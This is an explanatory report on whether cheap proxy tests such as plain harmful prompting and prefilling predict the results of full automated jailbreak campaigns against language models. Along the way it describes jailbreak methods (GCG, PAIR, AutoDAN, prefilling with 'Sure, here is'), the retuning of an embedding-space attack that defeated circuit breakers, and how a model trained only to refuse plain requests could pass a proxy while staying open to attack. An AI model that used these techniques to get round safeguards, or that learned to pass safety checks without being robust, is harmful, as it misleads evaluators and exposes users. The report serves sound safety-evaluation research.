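# Do evaluation proxies validated on today's models stay valid for models trained differently?

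## What a proxy evaluation is and what validating one shows

A proxy evaluation is a test used to predict the result of another test that takes more time and effort. In the safety testing of AI language models, the more demanding test is usually red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to get a model to do things its developer has forbidden. Red-teaming is slow, and it gets slower as safeguards improve. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, says that the institute's testers needed 40 times as much expert effort to get past the safeguards of one model as they had needed for another released six months earlier. The government's announcement of the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that finding a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, took minutes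 with one generation of models and several hours with the next.

Automation helps less than one might hope. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025), which tested low-compute attacks as predictors on 33 models, points out that an attacking program has to search an enormous space of possible word sequences. The efficient programs tend to suit one kind of model and do poorly on others, and large campaigns take thousands of hours of processor time. A developer who wants to compare twenty intermediate versions of a model cannot run such a campaign on each one. Sending each version a few hundred plainly worded harmful requests takes minutes, and if the share it answers predicts how it would fare under the full campaign, the developer has most of what the comparison requires.

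The reason for trusting a proxy evaluation is nearly always a correlation measured across existing models, but the next model may be trained differently.

### Refusals, attacks and defences

A developer first trains a chat model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The model also learns harmful information from this text that the developer does not want it to give out. A second stage of training turns the model into an assistant. The developer shows it example conversations, including some where a harmful request is refused, then has people or other models score its answers and adjusts it towards the answers that score well. This stage makes the model tend to refuse requests that resemble those in its training, but it does not delete the harmful knowledge, so a request that looks different enough may still get an answer.

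An attack exploits that gap. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines an attack as a transformation that turns a harmful prompt into a new prompt, for instance by adding an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's", or by rewriting the request in Base64, a scheme that encodes text as a string of letters and digits. Leaving the prompt unchanged counts as a special case, and is the proxy that takes the least effort to run. A judge then decides from the prompt and the response whether the attack worked. The judge is usually another language model, but can be a person or a program that searches for certain phrases. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets an answer that the judge marks as harmful, so a robust model has a low rate.

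Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate is an estimate of the probability that attacks of a given kind succeed on requests of a given kind, by the standard the testers care about. The judge only approximates that standard. They compare the situation to a clinical trial in which 65 per cent of patients survive three years on a new treatment and 40 per cent on the old one. The doctors want to know about future patients, and the comparison would be worthless if one of the figures were for two years. Similarly, an attack success rate from a hundred tries per request can't be meaningfully compared with one from a single try. A proxy evaluation relates two such estimates, and each has its own error in measuring what it is supposed to measure.

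Developers have added other methods to ordinary refusal training, three of which are relevant here. Adversarial training trains a model on adversarial inputs so that it learns to resist them. Circuit breakers, also known as representation rerouting, train a model to redirect its internal representations when it begins to produce harmful content. Unlearning aims to remove particular knowledge from a model, so that an attacker who gets past its refusals still can't obtain that knowledge. Training methods also change between successive models from the same company. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from a strong automated red-teamer, whereas GPT-5.1 had substantial robustness training but no attacks of that strength.

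### Validating a proxy

In this report, a proxy is a measurement used to predict another result, the target measure, which takes more resources to obtain. The source models are the ones used to fit and check the proxy, and the new models are the ones it is later used on.

To validate a proxy, the evaluator runs both tests on every source model and computes how closely the two sets of scores agree. Beyer and colleagues report three coefficients, each of which runs from −1 to 1 and measures a slightly different aspect of that agreement.

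Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line in a plot of the proxy against the target. Spearman correlation replaces each result with its rank and measures how well the two sets of ranks agree. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Kendall correlation also depends only on order. It is the share of model pairs that the two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

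The correlation coefficients can differ on the same data. Suppose four models answer 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 40 per cent of plain harmful requests, and 20, 50, 80 and 100 per cent of requests under the full attack. The models rank in the same order on both tests, so Spearman and Kendall are 1, but Pearson is about 0.74 because the points lie on a sharply bent curve. Which coefficient matters depends on the decision. The order is enough to choose the more robust of two versions. Enforcing a rule that the attack success rate stay under 5 per cent requires a predicted value, and even a perfect Pearson correlation can't provide one without the line that converts the proxy score into the attack success rate.

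### Which models the result is about

A correlation of this kind describes the source models. Whether it also describes the next model is a question of what educational researchers call population validity, the extent to which a result carries over from the population an experimenter can reach to the population the conclusion is about. Glenn Bracht and Gene Glass distinguished these two populations in their 1968 article on the external validity of experiments. *External Validity*, a University of Connecticut teaching page that draws on their article, gives the example of a spelling method that does best among fifth graders at a rural school but may not suit third graders. Under population validity, the page also includes the possibility that some characteristic of the subjects may interact with the treatment. For a proxy evaluation, the subjects are models and the characteristic is how their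 developers trained them. An interaction would mean that the proxy works differently on models with a certain kind of training.

Bernstein, Bohrnstedt and Borgatta (1975), in *External Validity and Evaluation Research*, take from the statisticians Cornfield and Tukey a picture of inference as a bridge with two spans. The "statistical span" runs from the observations to the population they came from, and the "subject-matter span" runs from that population to the wider one the researcher has in mind. For example, a random sample of people in a welfare-to-work programme in Minneapolis–St Paul in 1968 supports conclusions about that city in that year. The agency that pays for the study wants to know about the whole country in later years, and sampling theory cannot justify extending the conclusions that far. The paper argues that extending them is still reasonable to the degree that the two populations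 do not differ in ways that interact with the programme, and that repeating the study in different populations strengthens the inference.

For models, even the first span is weaker than it looks. Source models are mostly the ones that researchers could download and had the hardware to run, which Bernstein and colleagues would call selection by expedience. Many are also closely related, since developers often adapt a single base model into several products. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used 53 models from 31 families and resampled whole families to calculate its margins of error, because the scores of related models tend to be correlated. Thirty models from six families may therefore provide much less information than thirty unrelated ones. Testing more ordinary chat models does not strengthen the second span, from ordinary chat models to models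 with circuit breakers.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) draws the same distinction for machine learning, using validity theory from psychological testing. It represents every use of a benchmark as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that measurements M on a set of models F, together with assumptions A, support an inference I. A "generalization" inference goes from a score on a sample of test items to the expected score on more items of the same kind. It needs test data that are independent of the model, randomly drawn and sufficiently numerous. An "extrapolation" inference extends to other benchmarks and needs separate evidence that performance holds up across them. In image recognition, the paper finds that the ranking of models carries over to other benchmarks far better than their scores do, which is one reason to care about rank correlations. But this account treats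 the test items as a sample and the models as fixed. The user of a proxy also needs an assumption about models, which adding more prompts does not supply.

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the present question. It treats everything a developer controls in training, from the architecture to the data, as a recipe, and external validity as a matter of how much an effect differs between recipes. Its main example is the use of small models as stand-ins for large ones. It concludes that experiments on the small models alone cannot show whether the findings hold at a larger scale or under a different recipe, so testing this requires further experiments.

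König and colleagues see little danger to external validity in proxy measurements, because the evaluator applies them to the very model of interest. They place the risk in construct validity, that is, in measuring the wrong thing. This is right, but the evaluator's reason for believing that a proxy measures the right thing is a correlation across other models, so external validity still matters. In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a quick measurement, such as blood pressure, that stands in for a slow outcome, such as strokes. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the medical rule for surrogates to AI: a proxy supports claims about the outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the target population.

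### Why a proxy can work, and three ways to break it

If a proxy test and its target test agree, it is because both results depend on a property that varies across models. This property, R, might be a general disposition to refuse harmful requests however people phrase them. The proxy result is then P = f(R) + e and the target result is T = g(R) + u, where f and g both fall as R rises, e is whatever affects only the proxy, and u is whatever affects only the target. If the source models differ a lot in R and only a little in e and u, the two tests will rank them in nearly the same order.

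The existence of such an R is a hypothesis, and the names of the tests are not enough to establish it. Desai and colleagues ran 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety, and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models in only weakly related orders. So a high correlation between a proxy and its target is evidence that the source models share some property that affects both tests, but it doesn't identify the property. It might be robustness, or it might equally be how much a developer spent on safety training of all kinds, which would lower both results together without any closer connection between them. In that case, a new defence that improves only what one test measures would make the two results diverge.

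New training can do this by changing the proxy result alone. For example, a developer might train a model intensively to refuse plainly worded harmful requests. The model then refuses nearly all of them and the proxy falls to nearly zero, but an attacker who rephrases the requests gets through as easily as before. Kaur gives a way to measure how much evidence is lost. Let q₁ be the chance that a test draws harmful output from an unsafe model and q₀ the chance that it does so from a safe one. The strength of a failed attempt as evidence depends on the ratio (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). With q₁ at 0.9 and q₀ at 0.1, a single failed attempt moves the odds by a factor of nine towards the model's being safe. If the new training blocks the proxy test equally on safe and unsafe models, q₁ equals q₀, the ratio is 1, and a failed attempt provides no evidence of safety, however well the test separated the source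 models.

A change in training can also affect the target measure without affecting the proxy. Adversarial training against the particular attack programs in a red-teaming suite may greatly lower the target measure while the model still answers the same few plain requests as before. The proxy then misses a real improvement, which does little harm. Missing a new weakness is more dangerous. If a developer trains a model to handle much longer inputs, attackers may find new ways in that short, plain requests won't reveal.

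The relation between a proxy and the test it stands in for may hold across the range studied but change outside it. If every model in a validation study had an attack success rate between 30 and 100 per cent, the study doesn't show how the two tests relate at 3 per cent. The proxy also loses resolution at low rates. Kaur calculates this for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a well-known list of harmful requests. If a model produces harmful output on either 1 prompt in 100 or 1 in 200, seeing no harmful output in the test shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the factor is only 1.3, because a model with the higher rate would produce no harmful output 59 per cent of the time, and a model with the lower rate 77 per cent. A proxy that ranked models with high attack success rates very well may therefore be unable to rank models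 with low ones.

An evaluator who has only the proxy's result cannot tell a model that is far more robust than its predecessors from one that has merely learned to pass the proxy, because both score close to zero.

### One misranked model among thirty-one

A failure of this sort often barely lowers the correlation, even when someone tests such a model in full. If a proxy ranks 30 hypothetical models perfectly, the Spearman correlation is 1. Suppose a 31st model has a new defence, and the proxy ranks it the safest of all while the full test ranks it 26th. The correlation across the 31 models is still about 0.87.

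The new model's two ranks differ by 25. The 25 models that are actually safer each rank one place lower on the proxy, and the other five stay where they were. The squared differences add up to 625 + 25 = 650, so Spearman's coefficient is 1 − (6 × 650)/(31 × 960), or about 0.87. The proxy puts 25 of the 465 pairs in the wrong order, so Kendall's coefficient is 0.89. Either figure would look like a strong result, but a developer who used the proxy to pick the safest model would pick the new one, even though 25 others are safer.

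The same kind of mistake is conspicuous in a small study. Suppose a proxy puts five models in the correct order but gives the lowest attack success rate to a sixth model that ranks fifth of six on the target. The squared rank differences then add up to 20, and Spearman's correlation falls from 1 to about 0.43. The table compares these cases with the worst case for a single misplaced model, which ranks first on the proxy but last on the target. In every case, the other models stay in the correct order relative to each other.

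| Models in the study | Rank of the odd model on the proxy | Its rank on the target | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 31 | 1 | 26 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 31 | 1 | 31 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

In the worst case the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6/(n + 1), which approaches 1 as the study grows. Adding ordinary models makes the estimate for ordinary models more precise, but it also makes the proxy's error on the unusual model harder to see in the overall correlation. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that the proxy works for that model. For somebody who wants to use the proxy on the new defence, the study of 31 models contains one relevant observation, and the proxy got it wrong.

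## Predicting jailbreak robustness from cheap attacks on 33 language models

In February 2025, Beyer and colleagues tested whether quicker tests could substitute for red-teaming by comparing three of them with a large automated attack campaign on the same 33 openly downloadable chat models. The simplest test, which sends a model plain harmful requests, came closest to the campaign's ranking of the models, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94 across model families. Some of the models had circuit breakers or adversarial training, so the study also offers some evidence on whether a proxy works for models with unusual defences.

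### The full campaign and the three quick tests

The target measure combines six published attack methods into a "synthetic red-teamer". GCG and BEAST search for text that makes the model comply when appended to the request. AmpleGCG uses a separate model to generate such text. AutoDAN combines and alters existing jailbreak prompts to make new ones, PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request after each failure, and the sixth method is a fixed list of human-written templates. For each harmful request, GCG supplies 250 candidate prompts, AmpleGCG 200, the human-written templates 112, AutoDAN 100, BEAST 40 and PAIR 25, for a total of 727.

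Beyer and colleagues tried every candidate on the model under attack, including intermediate ones that some of the methods would normally discard. If any of the 727 candidates for a request worked, they counted that request as a success for the attacker. They used 300 requests from AdvBench, which made about 7.2 million attempts across the 33 models.

A candidate counted as working only if two separate judges flagged the answer as harmful. This precaution matters when one success in 727 candidates is enough. A single judge that wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless answers, with independent errors, would produce at least one false success on about half of all requests (1 − 0.999⁷²⁷ ≈ 0.52).

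The proxies are much simpler. In plain prompting, the tester sends the request unchanged and judges one answer. In prefilling, the request is also unchanged, but the tester writes the first few words of the model's answer, such as "Sure, here is", and lets the model continue. In the embedding-space attack, the tester directly adjusts the lists of numbers into which the model converts its input, in small steps, to make a harmful answer more likely. An outsider who can only type text could not do this, but it is much faster than searching through combinations of words. The six-attack campaign includes none of the three proxies, so the design does not guarantee a correlation.

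The table gives the average time per request on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor, and the resulting total for 300 requests.

| Test | Seconds per request | Time for 300 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 1 | 5 minutes |
| Prefilling | 1 | 5 minutes |
| Embedding-space attack | 5 | 25 minutes |
| Six-attack campaign | 1,731 | 144 hours |

A developer comparing twenty versions of a model would need four months on one H100 to run the campaign on all of them, but less than two hours to run plain prompting.

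### How well the quick tests agreed with the campaign

The broadest comparison covers six model families: Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen, Phi-3, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Plain prompting had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the campaign and a Kendall correlation of 0.83. Leaving ties aside, the Kendall figure means that the two tests ranked roughly one pair of models in twelve in opposite orders. One of the other two proxies had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 and a Kendall correlation of 0.73, and the other had 0.79 and 0.61. Beyer and colleagues do not specify in the text which figures belong to which proxy, but they conclude that prefilling is generally the worst of the three, so the lower figures are probably for prefilling.

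The 0.94 and the Pearson correlation of 0.87 beside it in the abstract can't both describe plain prompting, though a reader could easily assume they do, because Beyer and colleagues call plain prompting's Pearson correlation across families small. The 0.87 presumably belongs to the embedding-space attack, in which case no single proxy achieved both figures. The abstract of the version for a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, gives 0.86 and 0.97 instead, so small differences between these coefficients don't deserve much attention.

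Plain prompting ranks models well but is a poor predictor of the campaign's success rate on each one. Most models answered fewer than 5 per cent of the plain requests. The exceptions were extremely weak models, on which the campaign succeeded nearly every time. The prediction is poor partly because plain prompting gets one try per request while the campaign gets 727. If every try had the same independent chance p of working, the campaign would succeed on a share 1 − (1 − p)⁷²⁷ of requests. That is 7 per cent when p is 0.01 per cent, 52 per cent when p is 0.1 per cent, and 97 per cent when p is 0.5 per cent. Real attacks are less uniform, but the calculation shows how a difference of half a percentage point in plain prompting's success rate can span nearly the whole range of the campaign's.

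The same thing happened among models derived from Llama 3 8B, several of which answered almost no plain requests. Plain prompting had a Pearson correlation of only 0.62 there, lower than for either of the other proxies, though its rank correlations were at least as high as theirs.

Beyer and colleagues also followed two defences through training. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 1 and 300 steps of circuit-breaker training and tested it at various points, along with the original model and the official circuit-breaker release. All three proxies were roughly linearly related to the campaign's results. According to the text, plain prompting had significantly higher rank correlations, but according to the figure's caption, the three proxies had similar coefficients. Agreement was also high for continuous adversarial training, which trains a model on embedding-space attacks. But this comparison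 has only four checkpoints, and two unrelated tests would rank four models in the same order one time in 24.

### The floor effect

A test has a floor effect when many of the things it measures get the lowest possible score, so their scores don't distinguish them. Plain prompting has this problem with robust models. Suppose a model would answer 0.5 per cent of harmful requests of a certain kind. If a tester draws 50 such requests at random, the chance of seeing no harmful answer is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78 per cent. With 300 requests it is still about 22 per cent.

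Suppose one model would answer 0.5 per cent of harmful requests and another would answer 1.5 per cent. With 50 requests, both models score zero in 37 per cent of trials, despite the threefold difference. With 300 requests, this happens in about one trial in 400. This fits the data of Beyer and colleagues, in which the embedding-space attack ranked models better with fewer than 50 requests and plain prompting ranked them better with 50 or more. They expect that more requests will be needed as models become more robust.

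If a model gives harmful answers at a rate of p, a tester needs about 3/p requests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. That is 600 requests at a rate of 0.5 per cent and 6,000 at 0.05 per cent. Running 6,000 requests would take only 100 minutes at a second each, so writing that many different harmful requests would be the harder part. Repeating the old ones would not help in this set-up, because each model always chose the most likely next word, which produces the same answer every time.

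Repeating a request is informative when the model chooses its words with some randomness, as chat services normally do. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports sending 50 plain requests to three models and judging the answers in three ways. Under the method that checks whether an answer is specific and convincing, Vicuna 7B gave 12 harmful answers, while Llama 2 7B and Qwen3 8B gave none. Vicuna was also the most vulnerable overall across eight attacks, so plain prompting was enough to identify the weakest model. It did not separate the other two, although Qwen3 did worse than Llama 2 under seven of the eight attacks. Nguyen and colleagues then sent Llama 2 each of the same 50 requests 100 times. The judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, and an informal reading by hand found one for about 42 per cent.

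Some failures are so rare that a test may record none, but two papers propose ways to estimate the risk anyway. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports requests for which a harmful answer appeared only after 10,000 or more tries, and proposes a way to estimate such probabilities from fewer samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each query in a small test is to produce a given behaviour, then uses the largest of these probabilities to forecast the worst case among up to a thousand times as many queries.

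A finer measurement may still rank the models wrongly. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) tested four small models that all refused 100 out of 100 plain requests. They followed each model's most likely continuations and added up the probability of those that ended in harmful content. The total was 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.211 for Mistral 7B, so a developer would have concluded that Mistral was far less robust. But when they put the requests into 18 jailbreak templates, the total with the most effective template was about 0.91 for the Qwen models and 0.78 for Mistral.

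The ordinary attack success rate could not have settled the question, because with 100 sampled answers per template, all three models produced a harmful answer to every request at least once. The target measure was therefore at its maximum, while the proxy was at its minimum.

In *Sockpuppetting* (2026), another small comparison, a Qwen model complied with plain harmful requests less often than a Llama and a Gemma model did, but it was the most susceptible to the attacks tested. With one kind of prefilling, it complied with 98 per cent of requests. Together with Nguyen's result for Qwen3, that makes three studies in which Qwen models looked at least as safe as others on plain requests but did worse under attack. The studies used different Qwen versions and different attacks, and a handful of models can't establish a rule. But this looks like the sort of interaction between a developer's training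 and the test that could make a proxy fail, and the study by Beyer and colleagues lists only one Qwen model.

### What the defended models add

The appendix to the proxy study lists 36 models, three more than the headline count of 33: 24 released models and 12 that Beyer and colleagues trained themselves. Of the released models, two have circuit breakers and five had some form of adversarial training.

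This supports the proxy. If these defences had only taught models to refuse plain requests while leaving them open to the six attacks, several models would have ranked among the safest on the proxy and among the weakest on the target. A Spearman correlation of 0.94 is too high for many errors of that size, although a single model 18 places out of position among 33 would also give 0.94. The lower Kendall figure shows that the actual errors were more numerous and more spread out, but neither coefficient shows whether they fell disproportionately on the defended models.

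Many of the models are also closely related. Of the 36 in the appendix, 16 derive from Llama 3 8B and six from Mistral 7B. Twelve of the 16 are the authors' own checkpoints, nine from circuit-breaker training and three from adversarial training.

Checkpoints from one training run are useful for testing whether a proxy can help decide when to stop that run, but they are weak evidence about how the proxy would do on a different defence. As training goes on, the model answers fewer plain requests and the campaign succeeds less often, so the two results correlate. The number of training steps would also correlate with the campaign's success rate, but it is not a general measure of robustness. A proxy could do well along such a run because it tracks how much of that particular training the model has received.

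A developer with a new defence wants to know how well the proxy would have predicted the robustness of circuit-breaker models if it had been validated only on other models. The study reports no analysis that leaves out every model with a given defence and checks whether the relation among the remaining models predicts the results for those left out. Its data could probably support a rough version, but the answer would rest on very few independent cases, because the two released circuit-breaker models come from the same group.

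### Larger and newer models

Beyer and colleagues say that others should check their findings with different attack algorithms and model sizes. They describe their models as having fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), though two, Mistral Nemo and Phi-4, have 12 and 14 billion. All the released models date from 2024 or earlier, and no one appears to have repeated the whole experiment on larger models since.

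The closest work to a follow-up is *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026), which covers a much wider range of models. Helm, Liu and Yang collected answers from 82 models by 24 providers, including large commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They tried to predict how often 2,622 fixed jailbreak prompts would succeed against 79 of these models, using only a few answers from each. Their method finds earlier models that gave similar answers and combines their known success rates with the new model's own rate on the few prompts. With 50 prompts, it identified the most vulnerable quarter of the models with an average precision of about 0.94, compared with about 0.25 for random guessing.

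This is a good result for a test of only 50 prompts on a varied set of models. But the 50 prompts are a sample of the 2,622 that make up the target, so the task is easier than predicting the results of a strong attack from those of a weak one. Helm and colleagues also split the models at random 200 times, with 50 for fitting and 29 for testing, so a model in the test group would often have had relatives from the same provider in the fitting group.

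One finding from Helm and colleagues suggests that such relatives matter. Answers to harmless questions predicted vulnerability to jailbreaks about as well as answers to a typical category of harmful ones. Helm and colleagues take this as a sign of a general behavioural tendency. It could also mean that the method works partly by identifying the kind of model and predicting that kind's usual performance. If so, its predictions would become less reliable when a familiar kind of model was trained in an unfamiliar way.

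*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) offers a comparison of a different pair of tests on recent frontier models. It reports attacks on three Anthropic models using 7,826 harmful requests. One attack rewords the request once, using a persuasion technique, without adapting to the model's response. Another uses an attacking model to explore a tree of rewordings and drop the unpromising branches. The one-shot attack can serve as a proxy for the tree search. The last column excludes attempts that the model did not reply to.

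| Model | One-shot persuasion | Tree search | Tree search, replies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.42% | 5.02% | 9.74% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.00% | 8.52% | 10.13% |
| Fable 5.1 | 7.63% | 8.75% | 12.07% |

The three models rank in the same order under both attacks, so the Spearman correlation is 1, but the sizes of the gaps between them differ. Persuasion worked 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on its predecessor, Fable 5, whereas tree search worked 1.7 times as often. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 differ greatly on the proxy but barely on the target, where tree search succeeded 667 and 685 times. On requests about child safety, their order reverses between the two attacks. Persuasion succeeded less often on Opus 4.8 than on Fable 5.1 (2.9 against 4.6 per cent), but tree search succeeded more often (18.6 against 5.5 per cent).

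Franco points out that Fable 5.1 was tested some months later with a different attacking model, so part of its difference from the other two may come from the attacker. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 does not have this problem, and the proxy exaggerated that gap too. It showed a sevenfold difference, while tree search showed a 1.7-fold difference. Much of that smaller gap arose because Fable 5 often did not reply. When the models did reply, tree search was about equally effective against both.

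### The target is a stand-in too

The six-attack campaign is the more demanding test in this study, but it only approximates what developers worry about, which is a person or program determined to get harmful help from the model. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate describes attacks of a particular kind. Here, every candidate is a single prompt, so the campaign doesn't cover attacks that lead a model towards a harmful answer over several turns of conversation.

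Beyer and colleagues also ran each attack with its recommended settings on every model. The AmpleGCG generator, which supplies more than a quarter of the candidates, comes from work on Llama 2, and PAIR's attacking model is Vicuna 13B, which was already modest by the standards of early 2025. Beyer and colleagues write in their introduction that reliable red-teaming takes considerable manual work to fit an attack to the target model. They left that work out, understandably, since fitting six attacks to 33 models by hand would have been a huge job. The study therefore measures how well plain prompting predicts the results of attackers who do not adjust to the defence.

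The loss in the second step depends on r₂, the correlation between the campaign and a determined attacker's success, which the study does not measure. If r₁ is the correlation between the proxy and the campaign, the correlation between the proxy and the attacker's success must lie between r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)) and r₁r₂ + √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)). With r₁ at 0.94, that range is 0.55 to 0.96 if r₂ is 0.8, and 0.17 to 0.77 if r₂ is only 0.5. A proxy that predicts the campaign almost perfectly could therefore predict a determined attacker's success very well or barely at all.

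There is reason to doubt that r₂ is very high. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, a paper with the same first author, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judging can make it impossible to compare defences fairly. Such noise would weaken the relation between any automated campaign's results and real robustness. But it would probably affect all models alike, and a tester could reduce the noise with more data.

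A defence that happens to block only the kinds of attack used in the campaign is a worse problem. GCG and AmpleGCG account for 450 of the 727 candidates, and the strings they add mostly look like gibberish. A developer could train a model to refuse plain harmful requests and anything that ends in gibberish, and to recognise the well-known jailbreak templates. The proxy result would fall to nearly zero and the campaign's success rate would fall a long way too, so the model would still fit the correlation. But a patient attacker who writes a new kind of prompt might get through as easily as before.

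Adding more models with the same defence would make the correlation look stronger, because each would score low on both tests. Only an attack designed against that defence could expose the weakness. When testers built such attacks for circuit breakers, the published attack success rates rose considerably.

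## Circuit breakers and the embedding-space test

Circuit breakers act after a model has begun to comply with a harmful request, the point at which many automated attacks are counted as successful. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and reported low attack success rates even for an embedding-space attack. Within two months, other researchers had raised those rates to 100 per cent on the same models by changing the attack's settings.

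### How representation rerouting works

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, or vector, for every word or word fragment, and later layers work from the vectors of earlier ones. These vectors are the model's internal representations. Ordinary refusal training makes a model likely to open its answer to a harmful request with a refusal. If an attacker gets past that opening, the representations from which the model would write a harmful answer are still intact. Rerouting disrupts these representations.

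The training uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, which Zou and colleagues generated with an uncensored model. They left out anything that closely resembled the requests in HarmBench, the benchmark they later used to test the trained model. The retain set contains text the model should handle as before, such as ordinary instructional conversations and harmless questions that sound harmful.

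Llama 3 needed two adjustments because it already refused most harmful requests, and a model that is about to refuse does not have the representations that the training is meant to disrupt. Zou and colleagues therefore gave it harmful answers with the requests removed. They also added refusals to the retain set to preserve the model's existing refusal behavior.

Two copies of the model then read the same text. One is the original, which stays fixed, and the other is in training. For harmful text, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

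L_s = max(0, cos(h_orig, h_new)),

where h_orig and h_new are the two copies' vectors at a chosen layer. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The copies start out identical, so the loss starts at 1. Training turns the new vector away from the old one until the two are perpendicular, and there is no reward for going further because the formula counts any negative cosine as zero.

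For text in the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two vectors, L_r = ‖h_orig − h_new‖. It starts at zero and grows if training changes how the model represents ordinary text.

At step t of T, the total loss is c_s L_s + c_r L_r, where c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T. Training starts with all the weight on disrupting harmful text and ends with a weight of α/2 on each part. Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained for 150 steps, which took 20 minutes on one data-centre processor.

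This loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead. The later layers receive vectors unlike any they learned to use, so their predictions of the next word stop making sense. Steering the vectors towards a refusal, or towards the marker that ends an answer, would be a different method, which Zou and colleagues left to future work. A model with circuit breakers can still refuse politely, but those refusals mostly come from its earlier training. If an attack gets past the refusals, the model typically begins a harmful answer and then starts writing gibberish.

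A judge that looked only at the opening would count such an answer as a success for the attacker. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), which placed circuit breakers on a hidden capability, describes a related problem in which multiple-choice tests overstate how much of the capability a tester has recovered, because a model can pick a letter without writing anything coherent.

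### The original results

Zou and colleagues put circuit breakers on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They also built Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combines circuit breakers with other controls on its representations. For comparison, they included R2D2, a Mistral model adversarially trained against GCG. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for five of their ten tests, and the average of all ten.

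| Model | Plain prompting | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling | Embedding-space attack | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 57.8 | 88.7 | 69.5 | 95.0 | 92.1 | 76.7 |
| Mistral, adversarially trained | 16.5 | 7.8 | 59.9 | 46.9 | 46.3 | 31.7 |
| Mistral, circuit breakers | 4.9 | 11.2 | 23.3 | 4.9 | 15.7 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3 | 12.4 | 44.5 | 18.7 | 84.9 | 80.4 | 38.1 |
| Llama 3, circuit breakers | 1.2 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 9.6 | 3.8 |
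| Cygnet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.8 |

These figures were remarkable in 2024, and performance on standard benchmarks barely fell. Llama 3's score on MT-Bench, which tests instruction following, dropped from 8.05 to 8.00.

The table also shows a small proxy failure. GCG succeeded less often on the adversarially trained Mistral than on the one with circuit breakers, but the other four tests ranked the two models in the opposite order, most by a wide margin. A developer who used GCG as a proxy would have picked the weaker model, because that model's training had targeted GCG.

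Plain prompting looks much better. It ranks the six models in the same order as the embedding-space attack except for one swapped neighbouring pair, a Spearman correlation of 0.94. This agreement is evidence for plain prompting only if the embedding-space figures are reliable. Zou and colleagues described attacks on embeddings and internal representations as "proxies for worst-case assumptions about attacker capabilities". If an attacker with that much access succeeds only 9.6 per cent of the time, someone who can only type prompts should not do much better. But this reasoning holds only if the attack used is close to the strongest that such access allows.

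### The retuned test

In July 2024, Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler repeated the embedding-space test on the released models with three simple changes to the attack, without searching for the best settings. With circuit breakers in place, the attack's success rate rose from 15.7 to 100 per cent on Mistral and from 9.6 to 100 per cent on Llama 3. The original attack had been very sensitive to one numerical setting, so the low published rates reflected a badly adjusted attack as well as the defence. Researchers working on image classifiers had already seen this kind of mistake with defences that masked the gradients an attack follows.

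More important for anyone who wants a proxy, Schwinn and Geisler also found that the retuned attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time on ordinary models without circuit breakers. With the original settings, circuit breakers appeared to cut the attack's success rate on Llama 3 from 80.4 to 9.6 per cent. With the new settings, the rate was 100 per cent with or without them. The original attack therefore made the defence look stronger than it was, but the retuned attack cannot be used to distinguish defended models from undefended ones. Its correlation with another test across these models is undefined, because the formula divides by the spread of the scores, which is zero.

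The embedding-space proxy of Beyer and colleagues tracked their full campaign even during a run of circuit-breaker training. It did so only because its attacks failed often enough for models to score differently, so a more powerful attack might well have been a worse proxy.

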